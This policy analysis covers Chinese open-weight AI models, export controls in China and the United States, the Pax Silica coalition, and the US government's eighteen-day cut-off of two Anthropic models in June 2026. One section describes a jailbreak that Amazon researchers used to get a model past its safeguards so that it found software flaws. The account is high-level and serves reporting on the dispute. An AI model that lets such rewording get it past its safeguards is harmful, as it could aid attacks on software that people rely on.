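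A ministry can get some of the security more cheaply by using an open-weight model through a hosting company. Several companies can host the same model, so if one cuts the ministry off, it can move to another without rebuilding its applications. OpenAI's customers cannot do that if a ban covers OpenAI's models everywhere.

### How far behind the models are

In August 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House. Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed ones on 3 December. BOFIT cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. The estimates use different tests and criteria for when one model has caught up with another, so the difference between them does not show that the gap has halved since August.

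For a poor country, all of these figures are probably too low. They describe the best Chinese models, and Kimi K3 needs sixteen chips. A ministry with one chip would have to run a much smaller, weaker model. Many users may not mind. According to CRI Online, most of the people interviewed for the New York Times article wanted a dependable product that runs on limited hardware and had little interest in the most advanced AI. But a government content with a small model for translating farm advice might still feel the loss of a superhuman advisor keenly.

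### Who uses them

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use Chinese models. Chatham House cites nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Qwen, and Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open-source systems on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Such counts can overstate use because a company's servers may fetch the same file every time they restart, a developer may try ten versions and keep one, and cumulative totals never fall when people stop using a model. They can also understate use, since a single download can serve a million people, but overstatement is probably the larger error. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urged policymakers to look at how people deploy the models.

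OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 400 models, measures use more directly. Chinese models' share of use there rose from less than a quarter to roughly half in a year, according to the New York Times analysis that Xinhua cites. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and may be more sensitive to price than most. The figure also excludes anyone who buys directly from OpenAI or runs Qwen on their own machine, and it isn't broken down by country.

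Microsoft's estimates do. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives DeepSeek's estimated market share in 2025:

| Country | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | about 43% |
| Iran | about 25% |
| Syria | about 23% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11–14% |

Other press reports of the same data put Ethiopia at 18%. Microsoft (2026) starts from anonymous usage data from its own products and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that the researchers observe AI use on desktops and scale it up by each country's ratio of phones to desktops. This method is weak for Africa, where most people go online by phone. It would also miss Sunflower's farmers, who use a Chinese model without opening DeepSeek.

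The African shares are percentages of a small number of AI users. Microsoft estimates, according to iAfrica, that fewer than 8% of people in Ethiopia and Uganda and 8.7% in Kenya used AI in early 2026. If 14% of AI users in Uganda or Ethiopia chose DeepSeek, they would be about 1% of that country's population.

Outside China, DeepSeek had its largest market shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services face restrictions or people have little access to foreign technology. Its share there was three to five times its share in the four African countries. This fits the idea that people who cannot get American AI use Chinese AI instead, but Iran and Syria are also largely cut off, and DeepSeek had only about a quarter of the market in each. Availability also matters in other ways, as DeepSeek's share was often higher where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with it as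 the default chatbot. Individuals' use of DeepSeek also does not commit their governments to anything.

The evidence for Southeast Asia comes mostly from company announcements. According to Xinhua, the Chinese speech-technology company iFLYTEK has built a base model covering ten languages, including Malay, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, and has signed agreements with partners in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand. In Malaysia, it set up a dubbing and translation centre with a broadcaster. The company says nearly 600,000 overseas developer teams can build on its tools, but that figure does not measure how many products are in use.

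The users named in these accounts are start-ups, a telecoms operator, a broadcaster and a farmer, and governments are mostly missing. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, did build a 2025 version of its regional language model on Qwen, but Singapore is rich and has plenty of engineers. Michie also has an official role, which Xinhua describes as Kenya's "responsible AI governor", but his remarks were about his company's clients.

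### Why China gives models away

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of compute. Leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage puts the country about two years behind the United States. Publishing models also gives Chinese chipmakers specific models to design their chips for. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, similarly contrasts American spending on the largest models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid use. Users can download open-weight models and find their own chips to run them, so China can offer its models worldwide without having enough chips to serve everyone itself.

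China's open-weight models have become useful in diplomacy. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference at which China founded WAICO, and Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction without popular models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Emily Weinstein, a former US Commerce Department official, fears a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poor countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure incompatible with American systems. Huawei sold cheap telecoms networks that were expensive to replace.

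Chinese data centres make a country more dependent on Chinese suppliers than Chinese models do. A ministry running Qwen on Nvidia chips can switch to an American open-weight model over a few months, and using Qwen doesn't oblige it to buy from Huawei. Changing supplier is much harder if a Chinese company also provides the chips, cloud service and engineers. CRI Online reports that Chinese companies already offer African developers free computing credits and hands-on technical help, while American companies provide almost no local support.

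### Limits on exports

China's government has begun to consider limiting overseas access to its best AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in early July 2026, said the commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said the scope was unsettled and might extend only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested that developers file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. Under their proposal, the most sensitive models would be kept in China or not released publicly.

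Days later, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this to mean that the restrictions had been dropped. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft controls that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Models trained on what China classes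 as "core data" would face an outright export ban.

How strictly the rules apply depends on the form of access, as a ministry spokesman explained to Xinhua.

| How a foreign ministry gets the model | Treatment in the draft | Can it lose access later? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a model that is already public | Exempt | No |
| Downloads a restricted model that a company newly publishes | The company gets a near-automatic licence | Not once it has a copy |
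| Has a restricted model installed locally | Export controls apply | Depends on the contract |
| Uses a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls on model exports | Yes |

The rules are loosest for hosted access, which suits Chinese companies that want foreign customers and keeps the model under Chinese control. A state that fears being cut off would rather have the loosest rules apply to weights it can download and run itself. The rules are also lenient on new open-weight releases, but these would now need a licence, and the government could stop granting it automatically. Kimi K3 is already public, but its 2.8 trillion parameters put it over the threshold, so a successor of the same size would be on the list. The spokesman also promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which would give membership a practical advantage it has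 so far lacked.

Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, giving the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. These details are hard to provide for a model anyone can download. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", as Stan reported. The wording suggests that registering may amount to getting permission. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final rules appear to have followed by early December. The leading open-weight model at that point, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still Chinese.

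So far, the draft has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models, and China has not imposed a cut-off like the one the United States ordered in June. But Beijing now has a procedure for holding back the next model. If Beijing used it, countries already running Kimi K3 would keep the model and fall behind gradually, which would give them some time to look for another supplier.

The Action Plan's limit to non-sensitive technology already made it doubtful that China would share a superhuman advisor, and the draft controls make it more doubtful. The advisor would certainly rank in the global top ten, so its maker would need a licence to publish it, and the legal experts' proposal would probably keep it in China. This is an inference from a draft and a discussion among lawyers, but a state shut out of a Western advisor could reasonably expect, at best, hosted access to a Chinese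 one on terms Beijing could change.

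## The American AI export programme and the Pax Silica coalition

China's draft export controls have an American predecessor. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import and required licences to export closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold China proposed in October 2026. It exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later and began promoting American AI abroad instead. It has since considered requiring partners to stay out of Chinese arrangements.

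### The Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany, Norway and Taiwan | No cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, but also Poland, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Sudan and Zimbabwe | Almost none |

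No developing country was in the first tier. The cap was measured in Nvidia H100s, a leading chip at the time. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. American cloud companies could get approval to build beyond the cap, but could place no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one second-tier country.

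Most poor countries would never have reached these limits. A ministry that wanted sixteen chips to run Kimi K3 would have used about 1% of the allowance for small orders. The caps mattered to countries planning very large data centres, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. The ranking itself caused wider offence. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that second-tier status would damage relations with dozens of countries.

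The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the rule. Nobody can know, therefore, whether rationing would have sent second-tier countries to Chinese suppliers.

### From rationing to selling

Biden's officials had worried that too much American computing power abroad would end up serving China, while Trump's officials worried more about supplying too little. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 called for exporting the whole American AI stack so that other countries would not turn to "our rivals". *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, observes that this phrase refers to one rival, China.

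President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could apply from April to June 2026, and they submitted 78 proposals. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But GPPi reports that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

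On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia, which are groups of companies rather than states. It had planned to decide within about three months of receiving each proposal, but it took more than four months after the deadline. By then the scheme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, because another executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents. The new name covers present-day AI, whether or not a system outperforms human experts.

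### What a package contains

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to be able to supply five layers of technology, though a customer may buy only some of them. "Countries of concern" is a legal category that in practice mainly means China.

| Layer | Examples | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
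| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | At least 51% American content by value, with some flexibility |
| Data | Tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data | No company from, or controlled by, a country of concern |
| Models | Closed or open-weight | A company at least 51% American-owned, or an American company supporting an open-weight model from an acceptable country |
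| Security | Protection for models and the systems around them | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for farming, health or government | Same as for data |

An American company must lead each consortium. Foreign companies can join, but they need a special exemption to be the main supplier of hardware or models, and they can get one only for their home country. With an exemption, a Kenyan developer could provide the model for a package sold in Kenya, but not for one sold in Uganda.

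The department also refuses any consortium that includes a Chinese open-weight model. This would probably rule out Uganda's Sunflower, because its developers built it on the Chinese model Qwen. The call for proposals has no explicit rule for foreign adaptations of Chinese models, so a consortium might be able to argue for including Sunflower. Otherwise, an American consortium selling to Uganda would have to leave out one of the few models made for Ugandan languages.

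These conditions apply to sellers, and nothing in the call requires buyers to give up Chinese technology. A ministry could buy an American package and also run Qwen, a Chinese model. GPPi thinks the United States could later impose a stricter bargain by offering export-restricted chips only to countries that buy American products across the whole AI stack.

### Who pays

The customer pays for the AI package. A consortium chosen for the programme gets introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. It can also ask for direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political-risk insurance or money for feasibility studies. But the government doesn't promise any of this financial support, and each lending agency applies its own credit standards, so the countries least able to afford a package could also find it hardest to borrow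 for one.

Under the American programme, training for local workers is an optional part of a proposal, whereas capacity building is WAICO's first priority. But the American programme offers a complete working system, from chips to applications, which WAICO does not. A government with money but few engineers may value that system more than a training place in Shanghai.

The packages may be too large for many countries. *America's AI Exports Program*, by the Washington think tank IFP, warned that offering only whole data centres would exclude many important customers, and urged the Commerce Department to encourage smaller packages. It also recommended that the department favour cloud services run by American companies when selling to countries that are not close allies. That would spare the buyer the cost of building and staffing a data centre, but its access could be revoked. Salesforce's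 package is a cloud service of this kind. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes AI agents running on the company's cloud, which uses American infrastructure.

A consortium can choose its own target countries. The department considers a proposal stronger if American help could sway a buyer deciding between American and Chinese technology. This gives a developing country a reason to let Huawei bid, because competition makes American attention more likely.

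### What developing countries have received

No sale of one of the 33 packages to a developing country appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The consortia were then less than three weeks old, and being chosen brings government support rather than a contract (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Companies can also sell abroad without the programme. On 30 November the department opened a second route that could suit small countries better, because groups formed around a particular deal need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

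The largest recent agreement was with Qatar, which is rich. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will allow the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. QAI's share is twice the number in the old second-tier cap, and current chips are more powerful than the H100. In return, Qatar accepts controls on who can enter the data centres or use them remotely, and operators must verify their customers' identities.

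Critics doubt that the export programme will change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft, and fear that it will just approve deals that industry would make anyway. GPPi shares this worry because American AI companies already seem to sell abroad without much trouble. The best evidence that the programme makes a difference would be a sale in a country that companies would otherwise have ignored.

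American export controls may also hinder the programme. GPPi expected it to concentrate on large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Three days after naming the 33 consortia, the United States was due to publish a rule that repeals the Diffusion Rule but requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion of chips to forbidden users unusually likely in these countries.

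Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian company that wants its own chips therefore faces a licensing obstacle that Microsoft does not when it builds a data centre in Indonesia. The rule steers these countries towards hosting data centres run by companies that answer to another government, much as IFP recommended.

### What Pax Silica's members agreed to

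The export programme deals with companies and customers, while Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, deals with governments. About two dozen governments had joined by August 2026, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. GPPi says Germany and the European Union joined in June.

Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is barely a page and a half long. They express support for cooperation on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They want to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers and respond together when other countries sell goods at unfairly low prices. They also consider it important to help each other enforce their policies against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology.

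The declaration is non-binding. Members "recognize", "believe", "seek" and "intend", but they do not commit to spending money, banning exports or adopting laws. The declaration provides no way to settle disputes and, unlike WAICO's agreement, sets up no council or secretariat.

The main benefit the Pax Silica declaration offers is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner. Members can also take part in shared investments in AI projects. If the United States had a superhuman advisor, a member could cite the sentence about access when asking to use it, but the wording would not oblige the United States to agree. This is an inference from a text that was not written with such a system in mind.

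In August 2026 the State Department announced that it would work with Congress to commit up to $50 million to a system for certifying where AI goods come from, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and may spread to other countries. Faster customs checks would help a developing country that earns part of its income from shipping, but they would not give Panamanians an AI model or computing power.

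### The AI Opportunity statement

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second, looser document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories include Pax Silica's members and others that want to cooperate with the United States on AI. They support light regulation, joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and cross-border private investment. They also plan to expand access to AI compute and to develop trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models", which leaves room for governments that prefer models they can download.

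Signing the statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Reuters describes the signatures as symbolic, while Pax Silica's members can join shared investment projects. The difference in numbers suggests that about ten signatories are not Pax Silica members. The statement does not mention China or WAICO, and neither document forbids signatories from joining another organisation.

The signing came soon after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, which had led the European Union to stress its digital sovereignty. Axios reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Many of the governments he was courting want more control over their own AI, and he was asking them to depend on American suppliers just after the restrictions had given them a new reason to worry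 about doing so.

### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration to choose between the American and Chinese arrangements. Reuters had seen the undated draft and spoken to an unnamed US official. In the draft, the department argued that signing was a commitment and not just a "membership subscription". It told governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged them to "choose deliberately".

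The draft's central condition barred Pax Silica members from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but the official said it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". A country that joined China's framework would lose its place in the coalition. The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said it opposed making trade and technology political.

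This would be an exclusivity condition that Pax Silica's members had not accepted when they joined. Because the declaration is non-binding, the United States could not legally enforce the condition against a member, and the member would have no legal right to stay.

The draft letter's wording could also allow a country to belong to both groups, because it objects to initiatives whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's, and according to published accounts WAICO expects almost nothing of its members. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (Times of Central Asia, 2026) similarly argues that the important questions are what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects particular Pax Silica projects. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both, so if the letter applied only to current membership, it would force one government to choose. For signatories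 of the looser statement that are outside Pax Silica, it would serve as a warning about a coalition they might want to join.

The State Department appears not to have sent the letter. The Times of Central Asia reported that, a week after the leak, the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, wrote without giving a source that on 9 November the letter was still unsent and its wording could change. By early December, no report seems to have appeared that the department had sent, rewritten or abandoned it.

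The leak may still have achieved part of what the letter was meant to do. All 35 governments could read the warning in the press, and the State Department did not have to expel anyone. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) described WAICO's growth five days after the leak, but that growth soon stopped. The warning might have deterred some governments. But almost all the new members had joined before the leak, and growth may have stopped because the keenest governments had already signed.

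### The case for making partners choose

American officials want exclusivity partly because they fear that technology will leak to China. A partner could receive chips that the United States will not sell to Chinese companies, then resell or rent them to those companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule targets renting as a way round the sales ban. Data centres anywhere will need a licence to use advanced American chips to supply large amounts of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. One lax member can similarly undermine joint export controls.

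But WAICO membership is a poor guide to this risk. Singapore was among Pax Silica's first signatories and is not known to have joined WAICO, yet it is one of the five countries the bureau singled out over diversion. Brazil and Indonesia are also on the list and do belong to WAICO, but the bureau listed them because of diversion, not membership. The United States can address leakage directly by demanding inspections and customer checks like those in the Qatar deal, whatever organisations a country belongs to.

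The other worry is minerals. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and it used that position to retaliate in the tariff war that began in 2025. The United States wants suppliers that would keep delivering in a crisis, and it also hopes to deny China resources for AI. Kazakhstan matters because it supplies uranium for nuclear power stations, which can provide the large amounts of electricity that data centres need. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and provided 28% of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia.

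A supplier close to both sides might well give in to Chinese pressure, but expelling it from Pax Silica would not make its deliveries more secure and might make them less so. The United States had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July 2026, according to IANS. An agreement about a particular mine or refinery protects a buyer more than a rule about which organisations the seller's government may join.

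The unnamed official argued that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an organisation that China designed to promote a competing one. This argument has some merit, because if members can enjoy both sides' benefits without giving anything up, belonging to Pax Silica reveals little about what they would do in a conflict. A government that gave up WAICO and lost benefits by doing so would send a more convincing signal.

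### The objection

The objection is that pressure drives partners away. The China analyst Rui Ma argued within hours of the Reuters report that the letter might do the United States more harm than good, because the world could see one side using supply chains and access as weapons while the other promoted open technology. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports Ma's argument but also notes that China was considering limits on foreign access to its best models. The two sides therefore differ less than Ma suggested, though China has not asked WAICO's members to leave anything.

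Some former American officials expect a similar reaction to sudden export controls. After the order against Anthropic's models, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin", Axios reported. His forecast concerns which models people use, not which organisations their governments join.

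In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks through a scheme called the Clean Network. GPPi judges the results mixed, so both sides can cite the precedent. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are as worried as the State Department about the spread of Chinese standards, but they recommend that the United States take an active part in international AI bodies instead of standing aside. The United States would then compete with WAICO for influence without asking any country to leave it.

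An exclusivity condition also works only if countries would lose something valuable by breaking it. Qatar would hesitate to risk 300,000 chips. Most WAICO members are outside Pax Silica and have no such deal to lose, so the threat of expulsion gives them no reason to leave WAICO.

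## The eighteen-day cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which was then taking applications for its AI export programme, ordered Anthropic to stop supplying its two newest models to foreigners anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The episode is the best available evidence of how states react when they lose access to advanced AI, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a supplier shut out only developing states.

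### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted partners use the model to find and fix security flaws. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing.

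The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, three days after the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the letter's main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger.

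The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A cloud service has no good way to enforce such a rule. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that people sign up with an email address, nobody asks their nationality, and software that disguises a user's location is cheap. An American could also forward the answers to a foreigner. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

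### The security concern

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had used one to make Fable find flaws in software. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, relayed press reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned senior officials and that the administration was also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

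The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. These included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government cannot withdraw.

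Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models and the task. The department appears to have published no evidence for its side. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Based on the public evidence, the order removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

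### Why access inside the United States counted as an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas who shows a Brazilian colleague how to build a controlled machine needs the same licence as for sending the plans to Brazil, because the colleague could take the method home. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, wherever they were born.

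Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order covered citizens of every country, including Japan and Britain.

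Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is unsettled. Transferring the model's weights would be the clearest case, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable's customers also receive less than a program's object code, the form that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

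The government had two possible replies. It could argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build a cyber weapon. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard analysis called it "novel and uncertain". An American company sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. If it became law, it would remove most of the doubt.

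For users abroad, the doubt made no practical difference. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

### How each model came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks, and the two models returned on different terms.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
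| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls end, with sales resuming worldwide the next day | Controls end, but only a set of US organisations has access again |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". His letter of 30 June also had conditions. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique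 more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The controls on both models ended on the same day, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about when its foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos. Access to the two models has differed since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

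OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to partners the government had approved. It did so at the government's request, without any known export order. A foreign ministry can therefore be left without a frontier model even when there is no ban to challenge.

### What governments said

The loudest complaints came from rich allies, many of whom were meeting at the G7 summit in France that week. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. President Macron said France would not buy models that their makers could switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already proposed that middle powers share computing resources, and a German member of the European Parliament now called for a consortium to do something similar. According to The Jerusalem Post, diplomats also talked to Lutnick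 about wider access for "trusted partners". Such access would have done little for developing states unless Washington had counted them as trusted.

India was the most vocal developing country. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called at the summit for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, later said American officials had told him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He also wanted three or four reliable suppliers for important technologies. The American assurance seems to have been verbal, and it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's written right to bring the controls back.

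Singapore was much calmer. In a written answer to parliament on 7 July, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said frontier models helped with research and cybersecurity but made up a small part of demand, and that capable models were available for most other work. It planned to keep using several providers. It did not answer the member's question about how far behind the frontier Singapore could acceptably be.

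Official reactions from Latin America and Africa are harder to find. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spoke at the G7 about access to advanced technologies, especially AI, according to Correio Braziliense (2026), but that is too general to count as a response to the order. In draft policies published before the cut-off, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had described dependence on American technology companies as a threat to their security and sovereignty, iAfrica reported. The clearest African complaint came from a commentator, who objected in the South African newsletter johanosteyn that users in Johannesburg, Nairobi and Lagos had no notice and no appeal, and that their interests played no part in the settlement.

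### What governments changed

Very little of this talk led to a new budget, contract or supplier. France went furthest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that civil servants would get a tool built on models from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French firm to replace the American company Palantir. Bergen and Nussbaum also report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Palantir said its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still fully in effect. Lecornu spoke four days after the order, so officials had probably started both projects before it.

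The European Union's plan to reduce its technological dependence, which targets €422 billion in investment over a decade, predates the order, though it too may look like a response. The European Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before the order, and had not settled how to pay for it, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

The Indian government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to review the national AI strategy for gaps, The Free Press Journal reported. The 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion) for the country's AI programme had already been allocated. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year and calls to use Chinese models, neither of which was a government decision.

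Commercial evidence of a shift is no firmer. Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order, but the company had just released a new model. Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the previous week, so the cut-off cannot explain their lead. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another.

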